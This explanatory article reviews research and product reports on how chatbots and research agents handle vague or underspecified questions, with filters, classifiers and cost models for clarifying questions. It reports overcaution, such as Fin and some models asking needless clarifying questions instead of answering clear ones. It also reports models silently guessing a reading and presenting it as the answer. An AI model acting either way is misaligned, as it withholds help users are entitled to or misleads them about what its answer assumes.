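| Tongyi-DR | 84.0% | 76.3% | 68.1% | 62.4% | 33.4% |

Removing all the details cut the three agents' ResearchQA scores by 60% to 65%, and scores on the other two benchmarks by 26% to 53%. Preferences mattered least, although only 27 of the ResearchQA questions included any. Agents with stronger research skills lost more points, and Wen and colleagues conclude that these agents are more sensitive to missing details. But they also started with higher scores, and on ResearchQA all three agents lost almost the same share of their starting score.

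The averages hide large differences between questions. A missing detail does little harm if the remaining words still make the intended meaning clear. One question was about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy with nebulised tranexamic acid. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Another question was about how methotrexate works in "moderate-to-severe" eczema. DR Tulu discussed severe cases even without those words, and scored full marks both times. When "a fungus" replaced the name of a species that traps worms, the score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. But when "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent" replaced sodium hydroxide and zeolite, the score rose from 0.59 to 0.84, and the agent had guessed both substances from the rest of the question.

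With all the details gone, the agents also jumped between aspects of a topic more often and narrowed their searches less. More of their search terms came from neither the user's question nor anything they had read, which suggests that they were filling the gaps from their training. They found more new documents but didn't use more of what they found to guide later searches.

Checking the citations would not have revealed the problem. Wen and colleagues measured citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims attached to them. When all the details were missing, it went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant. Wen and colleagues conclude that missing details don't lead to more hallucination, the invention of false or unsupported statements, but their evidence covers only two agents, two benchmarks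 and claims that carried a citation. Someone who checked the sources of the report on tranexamic acid could find that they all supported its claims and still have a report about the wrong patients.

### Do stated assumptions make reports worse?

The agents usually gave no sign that anything was missing. On ResearchQA questions with all the details removed, GPT-5.4 gave none in 74% of runs, DR Tulu in 87% and Tongyi-DR in 93%. GPT-5.4 asked the user for clarification in 18% of runs, and the other two almost never did. A reply that only asks a question can't contain much of what a report should cover, so asking may account for part of GPT-5.4's loss. DR Tulu stated assumptions more often on another benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, where it did so in 51% of runs.

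Stating an assumption didn't seem to help. Wen and colleagues compared runs in which an agent stated an assumption with runs in which it didn't notice the missing detail. They did this for each of the three kinds of missing detail and for all three together. In three of these four comparisons, the runs with stated assumptions lost more quality.

This doesn't show that stating an assumption makes a report worse. As Wen and colleagues suggest, an agent may be more likely to notice a gap when the gap is serious. The gap is obvious in a question that says only "a fungus", but nobody would notice that "moderate-to-severe" was missing from the question about eczema. A question with a serious gap would get a poorer report whether or not the agent stated its assumptions. The comparison also pools different questions, agents and benchmarks. A proper test would give an agent the same questions twice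 and tell it to state its assumptions in only one of the two runs.

Even a proper test would undervalue stated assumptions if it used the same scoring, which depends only on what the report covers. Suppose two reports on tranexamic acid both discuss coughing up blood, but only one opens by saying it assumes the user meant this. They would get about the same score. If the assumption is wrong, the reader of that report can correct the agent after the first line, while the reader of the other may have to read several pages before noticing the mistake.

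### One fund, five correct returns

It can be hard to tell from a long report exactly which reading of a question the agent chose. This is easier when the answer is a number. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) used questions about Indian mutual funds, where they could calculate the correct answer for every reading from public price records. They found at least five readings of "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?"

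| What the investor holds | Period | Annual return |
|---|---|---|
| Regular plan, bought through a distributor | 3 years | 13.97% |
| Direct plan, bought without a distributor | 3 years | 14.72% |
| Regular plan that pays out income | 3 years | 15.12% |
| Direct plan, bought in monthly instalments | 5 years | 13.66% |
| Direct plan, bought with a single payment | 5 years | 15.67% |

On a million rupees, the first two differ by about 29,300 rupees over the three years. Yadav and colleagues use the term "frame collapse" for a model committing to one interpretation without establishing it or saying so. This includes unstated guesses and answers that mislabel a real figure. The team ran three experiments to find out how frame collapse happens.

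The first concerned the data that a model receives. A lookup tool returned either every candidate figure with a clear label or a single figure under a vague name. On the 14 questions where the single figure wasn't the one the user wanted, three older models gave 96 wrong answers out of 126, compared with 7 when they received the labelled figures. One question was how much money had flowed into a category of funds, net of withdrawals. The tool returned a field called "growth", which held the change in the funds' total value, and GPT-4.1 reported it as the inflow. The true inflow was about a third as large. Among newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave 99 wrong answers on the same questions and GPT-6.1 Sol gave 38. Sol usually pointed out the problem or asked a question.

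In the second experiment, eleven current models answered questions that left open which plan the investor held, or whether the money was invested all at once or monthly. The models could see the figures for both plans. Of 713 usable answers that gave a figure, 149 were silent guesses, and five models made 140 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol made none. Those two models also did the scoring, but an outside model that reread their answers found no silent guesses either. So at least some models released in 2026 reliably mention the other reading when they can see the figures for it.

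Even careful answers that reported both plans nearly always began with the one in the table's first column (130 of 145), and swapping the columns usually changed which plan came first. Nobody tested whether readers act on the first figure they see. When models guessed how the money was invested without stating the guess, they always assumed a single payment, even though the investor had written "I have been investing" since 2021.

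The third experiment added facts about the investor. In one case, an investor living outside India asked how much they would receive from selling an investment. The correct answer was 536,350 rupees because the fund must withhold tax from non-residents, and an agent that missed this would overstate the amount by 16,484 rupees. Yadav and colleagues chose Gemini 3.1 Pro for this test because it had failed in earlier trials. When they deleted the investor's residence from the records, it gave the figure for a resident in all 20 runs and never mentioned that the residence was missing. When the records included the residence, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked it up in only 1 of 10 runs if a tool's description mentioned it, but in all 10 if the tool or a checklist required it. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked it up without being told to and answered correctly in every run.

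Yadav and colleagues say their results show how these failures arise but not how often they occur. They wrote the questions themselves, didn't measure what real investors leave out, and chose the models in the third experiment for their weaknesses.

### Why does a fact check miss these errors?

Developers often check whether a chatbot's sources support its answer. "You need to renew by 31 March" passes that check because the council's page on parking permits gives that date. Replies giving the library card rule or the taxi rule would pass too. The check can't determine which of the three the resident needs, because that depends on a fact about the resident, and the check only compares the reply with the council's documents.

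In the 2025 workshop paper *Chatbot Evaluation Is (Sometimes) Ill-Posed*, Hopkins, Boggust and Suresh propose the term "contextualization errors" for replies that go wrong because the chatbot has misjudged what the user wants. They distinguish these from hallucinations because the reply may be true. In their main example, a user asked Google's Gemini for a portrait of America's founding fathers and got a racially diverse group of men. The image might have suited someone planning an imaginative retelling, but not a student revising for a history test.

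Hopkins and colleagues trace such errors to four sources. Three are in the user's message: ambiguous wording, missing information (as in "x + y = 36. Solve for z.") and unstated expectations, as with the portrait. The fourth is the chatbot itself, for example when a safety filter gives the same refusal to a novelist and a poisoner. They argue that making chatbots more factual won't necessarily reduce these errors. They add that people have trouble seeing what their own message lacks until they get the wrong reply, because they already know what they meant. The paper contains no measurements, but the argument fits what Yadav and colleagues found when they tried to catch wrong answers automatically.

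Yadav and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol judge 162 answers from their first experiment, all based on a single, vaguely named figure. Of these, 96 were wrong: 44 put a false label on the figure, and 52 were silent guesses. The "dictionary" in the table is a short note on what each data field measures.

| Did the judge know what the user meant? | What it saw besides the answer | False labels it identified, of 44 | Wrong answers it passed, of 96 | Acceptable answers it rejected, of 61 |
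|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Question | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| Yes | Question and data | 17 | 43 | 15 |
| Yes | Question, data and dictionary | 40 | 0 | 23 |
| No | Question and data | 23 | 53 | 15 |
| No | Question, data and dictionary | 40 | 42 | 17 |

Showing the judge the data didn't help much. It passed more wrong answers than before, presumably because it could now find each figure in the source, but the increase involved so few questions that it could be chance. The dictionary made a much clearer difference, letting the judge identify 40 of the 44 false labels whether or not it was told what the user meant.

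The last row matters most in practice, because a judge in a working system doesn't know what the user meant. Without that knowledge, the judge still rejected every false label but passed 42 of the 52 silent guesses. A silent guess does answer a vague question as worded, so passing one is hardly a failure of the judge.

Yadav and colleagues told one small model to state what the question asked for and what each figure measured before it answered. Its wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but its plainly correct answers also fell, from 11 to none, and it responded to the user with a question 33 times instead of once. Even when the data were clearly labelled and it had no need to ask, it did so in 21 of 53 cases.

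Human judges face much the same difficulty. Malaviya and colleagues had people compare pairs of replies to questions such as "Is coffee good for you?", sometimes with invented details about the asker, such as high blood pressure. The details raised agreement among human raters by about 3 to 5 percentage points and among model judges by roughly 3 to 10. In some cases they also reversed which of two chatbots ranked higher. Without the details, each rater has to imagine an asker, and may mark down a good reply because it suits a different one.

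The same method suggested that replies written without any details fit people in rich Western democracies better than others, although human and model judges agreed only weakly to moderately on this. If this is right, the harm from unstated guesses falls mostly on people who don't match a model's default assumptions about the user.

A judge might catch silent guesses if it had to reject any answer that doesn't say which reading of the question it assumes. It would reject "You need to renew by 31 March" and accept "If you mean your parking permit, you need to renew by 31 March", without being told what the resident wanted to renew. Yadav and colleagues suggested a rule like this but didn't test one.

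## How do operators use filters to make questions specific?

Fin is a customer-service chatbot from the software company Intercom. In December 2024, a support-desk operator complained on Intercom's user forum that Fin answered vague messages with technically correct information that often wasn't what the customer needed. The operator wanted Fin to ask a clarifying question first (Gardner, 2024, *Improving Fin AI responses to vague queries*). Someone had advised writing a workflow, a scripted branch of the conversation, for each vague question, but trying to predict them all seemed inefficient. One reply suggested looking for gaps in the help pages. Another suggested keyword triggers, but these would also have to be maintained.

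A list like this is never complete, because staff can add only the wordings they have thought of or found in the logs. If the council wrote a workflow for "When do I need to renew?", it would miss "Is my renewal due?" and "renewal date pls". The workflow would also stop questions it should let through. For example, "When do I need to renew?" is clear if the resident has just written "I've just got a taxi licence". The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) rules out fixes for particular queries in the British government's chatbot, because any improvement has to work across all the topics the chatbot covers.

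According to an undated notice from Intercom, Fin now asks for more information when a question is vague, instead of guessing the likeliest answer. Intercom says the share of queries resolved rose by up to 17 percentage points for some customers, but this is the best result, not a typical one. The notice may be older than Gardner's complaint, in which case the feature was missing some vague messages. Clarifying questions are on by default, according to Intercom's *Fin Agent Settings*. Developers can switch them off, but Fin then also stops passing customers to a person.

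By May 2026, *Fin AI won't stop making suggestions* (Herman, 2026) had raised the opposite complaint, that Fin kept asking what the customer wanted to know instead of answering questions about a device. An Intercom engineer replied that Fin mostly does this by design when it has no confident match, and that written instructions can't fully turn it off. The following month, Salesforce agreed to buy Fin for $3.6 billion (Deutscher, *Salesforce to acquire customer service automation startup Fin for $3.6B*, 2026), so Fin's behaviour may change again.

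A filter is a check, required field or rewriting step, placed before the answer, that blocks, narrows or completes a question that is too vague. A workflow for one particular question is a very narrow filter. These are more general:

| Filter | What goes in | What it decides | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | A message and a form | Which required details are missing | A question about a missing detail, or a complete form |
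| Menu or metadata filter | The user's choice, or a known fact about the user | Which documents could apply | A smaller set of documents to search |
| Classifier | A message, sometimes with earlier messages or retrieved context | Whether the question is clear or vague | A label that leads to an answer or a clarifying question |
| Rewriting | A message and the conversation so far | Which missing details the conversation supplies | A question that makes sense by itself |
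| Suggested questions | A question the system can't answer | Which similar questions it can answer | One or more questions to choose from |

### Required fields

The required field is the oldest of these. GUS, a program that Daniel Bobrow and colleagues at Xerox described in 1977, acted as a travel agent booking a return trip to a city in California. It used a method now called slot filling. It kept a form with slots for details such as the destination, date and departure time. After each message, it filled the slots it could and asked about one that was still empty.

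The council's form would start with a slot for the thing to be renewed. If the resident says "parking permit", the form is complete, because all parking permits lapse on 31 March. For a library card or a taxi licence, the chatbot needs another slot for the date the council issued it. So the required details depend on earlier answers, and someone at the council has to know the renewal rules well enough to write down which details each item needs.

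Current chatbot builders still work this way. Kocur's *Filters* describes how an operator using the product ChatBot can require an email address before the chat starts. A chatbot can also ask for the address during the conversation, and it repeats the question if the reply isn't in the right form. The chatbot checks only the form, so it accepts any well-formed address.

Fin's operators write such requirements as plain-language rules, which Intercom calls Guidance. Intercom's *Train Fin to behave like your best agents* gives the example of a customer who reports a bug. Fin must find out whether they use an iPhone or an Android app before answering. Under another rule, Fin gets the customer's country from their record before answering a question about delivery, so the customer doesn't have to supply it. In Sher's *Fin Guidance best practices*, when a customer asks about refunds without giving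 a purchase date, Fin asks for it.

A language model can also identify which details are missing. HighLevel's *Clarifying Agent in AI Builder* describes a tool that builds automated workflows for businesses. When asked to "follow up with the customer", the tool used to make assumptions and build a whole workflow, which users then had to correct, often several times. It now asks up to three questions first. Level Up Pipeline's *Clarifying Agent in AI Builder* adds that users can skip every question and let the model decide. This helps users who can't answer the questions, but the tool then has to make assumptions again.

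### Menus and metadata filters

Metadata is information about a document, such as its subject, date or intended audience. If a resident chooses "Taxi licences" from a menu, the chatbot can limit its search to pages with that label. The model won't receive the page on parking permits, so its date can't end up in the answer.

Some operators filter documents before anyone asks a question. The Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, the official record of GOV.UK Chat, reports that metadata filtering cuts more than 700,000 pages to about 100,000, mainly to remove personal data and secondly to remove pages that don't suit a chatbot. This makes some wrong answers less likely, but it can't settle what a particular user means, because the chatbot searches the same pages for every question.

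A filter can also use facts the user never typed. In ChatBot, operators can start a different conversation based on the web address of the page where the visitor opened the chat. A resident who opens the council's chatbot from the taxi page probably wants to know about taxi licences. But some residents will have opened the first page they found, so it is better for the chatbot to state this guess in its answer than to use it to hide every other page.

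Filters on the wording of a message are cruder. Kocur gives the example of a chatbot that helps students and teachers find books. It sends messages containing "teach" down one path and those containing "student" down another, so a student who writes "My teacher wants us to read Macbeth" would go down the path for teachers.

### Labelling a question as clear or vague

A classifier sorts messages into categories. GOV.UK Chat uses a language model to do this. The model chooses from a fixed set of response strategies, including one for greetings, one for requests for advice, and one for questions that government guidance can answer.

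The Government Digital Service added clarifying questions after a trial on its website, in which 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. Some people worded their questions in ways the chatbot couldn't answer with confidence, and some of them got no answer. The Service reports in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that the chatbot now answers 88% of questions within its scope. This figure doesn't show how much the clarifying questions helped, because there is no earlier rate to compare it with and the team also changed other parts of the system.

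A classifier mislabels some vague questions as clear and some clear questions as vague, and the less visible kind of mistake can be the more common one. Suppose the council's chatbot receives 1,000 questions, 200 of them vague, and its classifier correctly labels 77% of the vague questions and 77% of the clear ones. Huang and colleagues' classifier reached 77% accuracy overall on its hand-checked questions.

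- Of the 200 vague questions, it catches 154 and misses 46.
- Of the 800 clear questions, it lets 616 through and stops 184.

It stops 338 questions in all, and 184 of these, or 54%, were clear. More than half of the residents who have to answer a clarifying question had therefore asked a perfectly good one. In general, if v is the share of questions that are vague, r the share of vague questions caught and s the share of clear questions let through,

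share of stopped questions that were clear = (1 − v)(1 − s) / [(1 − v)(1 − s) + v × r].

With the same classifier, this share is 23% when half of all questions are vague and 85% when one in twenty is. To judge a classifier, an operator therefore needs to know what fraction of questions are vague as well as how accurate the classifier is.

Adding a second check doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the council runs two such classifiers that make their mistakes independently, and the chatbot asks for clarification whenever either one labels a question vague. Together they catch 189 of the 200 vague questions but also stop 326 of the 800 clear ones, so 63% of the stopped questions are clear. If the chatbot asks only when both classifiers agree that a question is vague, it stops 42 clear questions but catches 119 vague ones.

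### Can a small trained model do better?

He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026) trained models for this one job in an IBM study, *A Small Model Asks Better*. They trained them on ClariEdge, a collection of 3,892 conversations whose last question was either clear or "ambiguous", their word for underspecified.

The most useful examples were clear questions that look ambiguous. He and colleagues got many of them by accident. They told a large language model to add an ambiguous question to the end of existing conversations, then found on review that the conversation often made the meaning clear. For example, "What are their capabilities?" looks ambiguous alone but not right after a message about bots. "Price?" can also be clear if the user wants the price of everything under discussion. The collection contains 821 of these questions, 2,000 obviously clear ones and 1,071 ambiguous ones.

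He and colleagues trained two small Granite models, each with about 3 billion parameters, and a larger OpenAI model by adding a small set of extra parameters to each. They tested these models on 383 conversations left out of the training data and compared them with seven models given only written instructions. The better Granite model labelled 96.6% of the conversations correctly, compared with 79.4% for GPT-4o, the best of the models given only instructions.

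The overall figures don't show that some models err in opposite ways. GPT-4o identified only 48.1% of the ambiguous questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, identified 93.3% but also labelled more than half of the deceptive questions ambiguous. The table applies the results of four of the models to the council's 1,000 questions, assuming that about 28% of the clear questions are deceptive, as in the test.

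| | Vague questions caught, of 200 | Clear questions stopped, of 800 | Share of stopped questions that were clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 96 | 72 | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, instructions only | 162 | 175 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, instructions only | 187 | 275 | 60% |
| Granite-4.1-3B, trained | 183 | 11 | 6% |

The models that Su and Cardie tested almost never asked for clarification unprompted. GPT-5.6 Sol's result suggests that an operator who tells a model to look for ambiguity can make it ask far too often, as Herman found with Fin.

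Most of the difference came from the deceptive examples. When He and colleagues trained the other Granite model without them, its accuracy on deceptive questions fell from 87.3% to 35.4%. Its accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 84.6% to 97.1% because it labelled questions as ambiguous more often overall. An operator who trains a classifier only on obviously vague and obviously clear questions should expect the same result.

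Some of the trained models' lead may come from how He and colleagues built the test. With retrieved context, Granite-4.1-3B labelled all 196 questions correctly, but none of them were deceptive. People had written the ambiguous questions specially, while the clear ones came from ordinary conversations, so a trained model could learn to tell them apart by style. The questions without retrieved context are a fairer test, because the same process produced the deceptive questions and many of the ambiguous ones. On these, Granite-4.1-3B correctly identified 84.5% of the ambiguous questions and 96.2% of the deceptive ones, still a much better balance than any model given only instructions achieved.

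He and colleagues also trained the models to write a clarifying question whose form depends on how many readings the user's question has. If there are two or three, the model lists each one with a short answer. If there are four to eight, it lists them without answers, and if there are more than eight, it just asks which one the user means. The council's case has three readings, so its chatbot would give all three renewal rules and then ask which one applies.

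Models that were given only instructions, without training for the task, often left out possible readings of a question. When GPT-5.6 Sol had retrieved context, 96% of the options it listed were correct, but it listed only 64% of the options it should have, compared with 91% for the trained Granite-4.1-3B. For example, a clarifying question that offers only parking permits and taxi licences is of little help to a resident asking about a library card.

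### Rewriting a question from the conversation

Many vague questions need no clarifying question, because the user has already given the missing detail. A rewriting step combines the latest message with the earlier ones. If a resident has just mentioned a taxi licence, "When do I need to renew?" becomes "When do I need to renew my taxi licence?" The chatbot then searches with the rewritten question and finds the right page.

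*A Small Model Asks Better* gives an example of a user who says they work in the Northeast division and later asks when "this division" offers its services. A rewriting step could replace "this division" with "the Northeast division". *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study by Sarkar and colleagues in which a system rewrote users' instructions to fill in missing details, and the model's replies improved.

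Rewriting can produce the wrong question when the user has changed the subject. A resident might discuss a parking permit, then find their library card and ask "When do I need to renew?", meaning the card. The rewriting step would turn this into a question about the permit. The mistake is hard to catch because the model that writes the answer receives only the rewritten question, which looks clear. The chatbot can reduce the risk by showing the user the question it is answering, so the user can spot a wrong guess.

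### Suggesting questions the system can answer

Sometimes an operator's system can't answer the question at all but could answer a similar one. The database researchers of the 1980s dealt with this by relaxing the query. Spaeh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Query Suggestion for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Dynamic In-Context Learning*, have a language model write a replacement question and offer it to the user. The study, from the software company Celonis, used agents that answer questions about business records. The method works like this:

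1. A language model replaces the specific values in the user's question with blanks. "How many invoices were processed in September 2021?" becomes "How many invoices were processed in [timespan]?"
2. The program finds up to five similar past questions that the agent answered and up to five that it couldn't, each with a note on why.
3. Using these as examples, the model writes a similar question that the agent should be able to answer.
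4. The model fills in the blanks with the user's own values where it can. If one of them caused the failure, it uses an alternative from the records.

A language model uses the agent's working to label each past question as answered or unanswered, so nobody has to label them by hand. Some of these labels are wrong, so the program groups similar questions and roughly follows the majority label in each group.

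Spaeh and colleagues tried this on three agents. They tested two of them on 2,029 questions about invoices that users had typed over two weeks. The agent that could run calculations answered 488 (24%), and the one that couldn't answered 391 (19%). These rates are low partly because many of the questions came from users of other agents with different abilities. The third agent handled orders. Its answered and unanswered questions add up to 2,802, but the stated total is 2,766, so its figures need some caution.

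The agents could answer more of this method's suggestions than those from a model with a fixed set of examples or from a program that reused the most similar answerable question. This method's suggestions were also closer in meaning to the original questions. About 500 past questions were enough for most of the improvement. Spaeh and colleagues show these comparisons only in charts. GPT-4o both wrote the suggestions and judged whether the agent had answered them, and no users said whether the suggestions were what they wanted.

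A suggested question can be similar to the original and answerable without being useful. In one example, the user asked for the average number of days by which payments were late. The agent couldn't calculate averages, so the method suggested asking for the total number of invoices paid late. The user can't tell from that count how late customers usually pay. When a question is vague, the suggestions give the user options to choose from. For example, the council's chatbot could offer the resident "When does my parking permit lapse?" and two similar questions.

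### The renewal question passes through a chain

Operators usually combine filters, and the order matters. Suppose the council sets up a chain like this, and a taxi driver who has sent no earlier messages asks "When do I need to renew?"

1. A check for personal data finds no phone number, email address or card number, so the question goes on.
2. The rewriting step looks for the missing detail in the conversation and finds nothing, so the question stays as it is.
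3. A classifier reads the question and wrongly labels it clear.
4. The chatbot searches the council's pages and finds three renewal rules. A second classifier sees the question together with these pages and labels it vague.
5. The chatbot gives the three rules and asks which one applies. The driver chooses "Taxi licence".
6. A metadata filter limits the next search to pages about taxi licences.
7. The page says that a licence lasts one year from the day the council grants it, so the chatbot asks for that date. The driver enters 12 November 2025.
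8. The rewriting step produces "When does a taxi licence granted on 12 November 2025 run out?", and the chatbot answers "12 November 2026."

He and colleagues recommend running their model twice, as in steps 3 and 4, because some questions look clear until the documents show more than one reading. Rewriting has to come before the classifiers, or the classifiers will stop questions that the conversation has already made clear. The chain would be shorter if the driver had signed in, since the council's records would supply both missing details.

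Even the check for personal data can block specific questions. GOV.UK Chat rejects any question that contains a string of 16 digits, on the assumption that it is a payment card number. If the council used the same check and its library cards had 16-digit numbers, the chatbot would reject a resident's question for including the card number.

Each added step can introduce an error. If a question depends on four decisions, each is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all four are right only about 81% of the time. The filters can also duplicate each other. According to Intercom's instructions for developers, an operator can have its own program work out what the customer means before passing the question to Fin. The operator then has good reason to switch off Fin's own clarifying questions, because otherwise the customer may have to clarify the same thing twice.

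### Why can't the operator just write better instructions?

Many of these filters are instructions to a language model, and instructions can be underspecified too. Under one of Intercom's sample rules, Fin should ask for more information if a customer opens with only one or two words and the question isn't clear. "When do I need to renew?" is longer than that, so the rule doesn't cover it. A pricing rule that Sher offers as a good example requires Fin to ask which plan the customer is interested in, but also to quote the lowest price unless the customer names a plan. The rule doesn't specify whether Fin may quote that price before the customer replies.

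In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when operators leave requirements out of their instructions. Models could infer the missing requirements in 41.1% of cases. But prompts with missing requirements were twice as likely to get worse when the model or the wording changed, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. So a chatbot that asks good clarifying questions without being told to may stop doing so when the supplier updates the model. The Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat so that it can switch to newer models, which makes it sensible to run the same set of vague questions through it after every switch.

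Yang and colleagues found that writing down every requirement didn't reliably help, because models can follow only so many instructions at once and requirements can conflict. For example, the council might tell its chatbot to ask what the resident is renewing and also to settle every query in a single reply. The chatbot can't do both when the resident asks only "When do I need to renew?" Standard tools that improve prompts automatically also made little difference. A method that took the requirements into account did 4.8% better on average than the alternatives, a modest gain.

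Fin operators can have at most 100 pieces of Guidance in use at once, according to Intercom. A forum post, *Let Fin use more pieces of Guidance for each response*, claims that Fin refers to only two of them per reply, even when more are relevant. If this is right, Fin may apply rules about spelling and tone and leave out one about clarifying questions. Sher advises operators to give each rule a single purpose and remove rules that conflict. This helps, but even a clear rule may fail. According to Fin's own advice, Guidance can make broken or invented web links less frequent but can't fully prevent them.

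An operator does better to build essential checks into the program than to put them in the model's instructions. The program always enforces a required field, but a model may overlook an instruction to ask for the date. The instructions can then be shorter and deal with matters that need judgement, such as how to word the question.

### What do users do when a filter stops them?

Some users try to bypass the chatbot. In the replies to Gardner, one operator reported that customers clicked "Talk to a person" after a single query and expected a human right away. Another, in November 2025, had customers whose first message was "Talk to a person" or "create a case", which left the human agents with no idea what the problem was. That operator's automatic task for handling this started only about one time in ten, but new rules and an extra branch in the workflow later seemed to work. These few forum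 complaints show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Nathan Sudds, the first person to answer Gardner, suggested that when a customer clicks the button to request a human, Fin could ask for the details the agent will need and then try to answer with them itself. Customers have more reason to reply at that point, because answering is part of getting the help they asked for. ChatBot can also count how often a conversation has reached its fallback message, so an operator could pass the customer to a person after, say, the second time.

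A user who stays when no option fits may choose any option that lets them continue. Suppose a resident wants to report a lost library card, but the council's menu offers only renewal dates for the three items. The resident might choose "Parking permit", and the metadata filter would then hide every page about libraries. An option such as "Something else" or a text box avoids this. Dartmouth's *How do I use the Ask Questions tool to improve results?* describes a university tool that asks multiple-choice questions but lets users write their own answers or skip.

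Required fields can lead to the same behaviour. A taxi driver who can't remember when the council granted the licence may enter today's date because the field can't be left blank. If the driver does this on 7 October 2026, the chatbot will answer that the licence runs out on 7 October 2027, when it runs out on 12 November 2026. The council's log will contain a complete question and a definite answer. If the form had an "I don't know" option, the chatbot could tell the driver that the licence lasts one year from the day it was granted and to look for that date on the licence.

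## When is a clarifying question worth its cost?

A clarifying question takes up the user's time, so a chatbot should ask one only when guessing would do more harm on average. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong answer costs L, and having to answer a question costs k. Let p be the probability that the user means the likeliest reading. If the chatbot answers that reading straight away, the user gets on average

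p − (1 − p)L.

If it asks first and the reply settles the matter, the user gets a right answer less the cost of the question, 1 − k. Asking is therefore better when

k < (1 − p)(1 + L).

Here 1 − p is the chance that a guess is wrong, and 1 + L is what the user loses by getting a wrong answer instead of a right one.

Suppose half the residents who ask the council "When do I need to renew?" mean a parking permit, 30% mean a library card and 20% mean a taxi licence. If L is 0.5, the chatbot should ask which one they mean as long as answering takes less than 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the time a right answer saves. If a right answer saves a ten-minute telephone call, the limit is seven and a half minutes, and choosing one of three buttons takes a few seconds. If 90% of residents meant the parking permit, the limit would fall to 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, or a minute and a half. That is still enough time to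 choose a button, but not to look for a document in another room.

With a single L, every mistake counts the same. Suppose instead that L for the parking date is only 0.1 for a library user but 5 for a taxi driver, because the driver may work without a licence as a result. With the first set of shares, the threshold becomes 0.3 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.53. Most of this comes from the taxi drivers, although theirs is the least likely reading.

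### Listing the answers or stating an assumption

The chatbot could also briefly answer every interpretation of the question: "Parking permits lapse on 31 March, library cards after three years, and taxi licences after one." Let m be the effort of reading the extra words. The list is better than a clarifying question when m is less than k, and better than a guess when m is less than (1 − p)(1 + L). For the renewal question, the list is clearly better, because reading one more line takes less effort than replying.

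Listing an answer for each reading is worse than asking a clarifying question when there are many readings or the answers are long. If each extra reading lowers a response's value by 0.05 and a clarifying question lowers it by 0.2, the list is better for up to four readings and worse for six or more. He and colleagues, who trained small models to ask clarifying questions, stopped listing answers after three. A research agent can't reasonably write three long reports when the user needs only one. A list may also leave out something the user needs. For example, a driver who has forgotten when the council granted the licence still won't know the date after reading the list.

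A stated assumption requires fewer replies than a clarifying question, which everyone has to answer. "If you mean your parking permit, you need to renew by 31 March" answers half the residents at once, so only the other half have to write back. If writing back takes no more effort than answering a question, the stated assumption would always be better, provided everyone noticed the condition, but some people won't. With L at 0.5 and the effort of either kind of reply set at 0.1, asking becomes better once about 7% of the people with a different reading overlook the condition. If 90% of residents mean the parking permit, the threshold rises to 64%. So a stated assumption suits a question with one dominant reading, and a list or a clarifying question is better when the readings are more evenly split.

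### When asking doesn't settle the matter

The rule assumes that the user replies. Suppose instead that a share d of users leave when the chatbot asks them something, and get nothing. Only those who stay bear the cost k, so asking is worth (1 − d)(1 − k) on average, and it beats guessing only when

(1 − d)k < (1 − p)(1 + L) − d.

When 90% of residents mean the parking permit, even an effortless clarifying question does more harm than good if more than 15% of them leave when asked. When only half mean the permit, that threshold rises to 75%.

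A reply can also be unclear. A resident who answers "the yearly one" could mean the parking permit or the taxi licence, so the chatbot has to either ask again, doubling the effort, or guess anyway.

A clear reply from the user doesn't help if the chatbot doesn't have the answer. If it has the answer to a clear question with probability a, whichever reading the user meant, the threshold becomes a(1 − p)(1 + L). For the renewal question, the cost threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.3 if the chatbot has the answer only 40% of the time.

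Finally, the chatbot may estimate p poorly, and overestimating it usually does more damage than underestimating it. Suppose L is 0.5 and k is 0.1. If the chatbot believes p is 0.95 when it is really 0.6, it will guess, and its users will on average be worse off by 0.5 than if it had asked. If it believes p is 0.6 when it is really 0.95, it will ask needlessly, and they will on average be worse off by only 0.025 than if it had guessed.

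### Do users mind being asked?

The council would need to know k and d to apply any of this, and there is little evidence on either. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, cite studies from 2016 and 2020 in which people answered clarifying questions from search engines and older conversational systems. They thought that whether people would do the same with chatbots built on language models still needed study. The complaint that Fin kept asking instead of answering shows that some operators find the questions a nuisance, but not how many users do.

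Microsoft researchers Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) took a less direct approach in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, counting three things they expected to annoy users: wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions. A simulated user had a particular reading of the original question in mind, corrected the model when it assumed something else, and answered clarifying questions relevant to that reading. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA. The first three rows are averages per conversation, and irrelevant questions count for less if asked early.

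| | No instruction | Told to ask when a question is ambiguous | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Repeated questions | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant questions | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Length in turns | 1.90 | 4.20 | 2.10 |
| Conversations with none of these faults | 31.8% | 24.6% | 39.5% |
| Final answers correct | 63.5% | 59.8% | 64.7% |

Telling GPT-5.4 to ask clarifying questions cut its wrong assumptions by two thirds, but conversations became more than twice as long and the final answers were no better. Some of its questions were about things the user had already explained. For example, after a user explained what a "why" question was about, the model kept asking about finer distinctions within the same point. It also asked for confirmation when it had already understood. To write the tuned instructions, Dutta and colleagues looked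 through 600 conversations for recurring mistakes like these and added advice against them.

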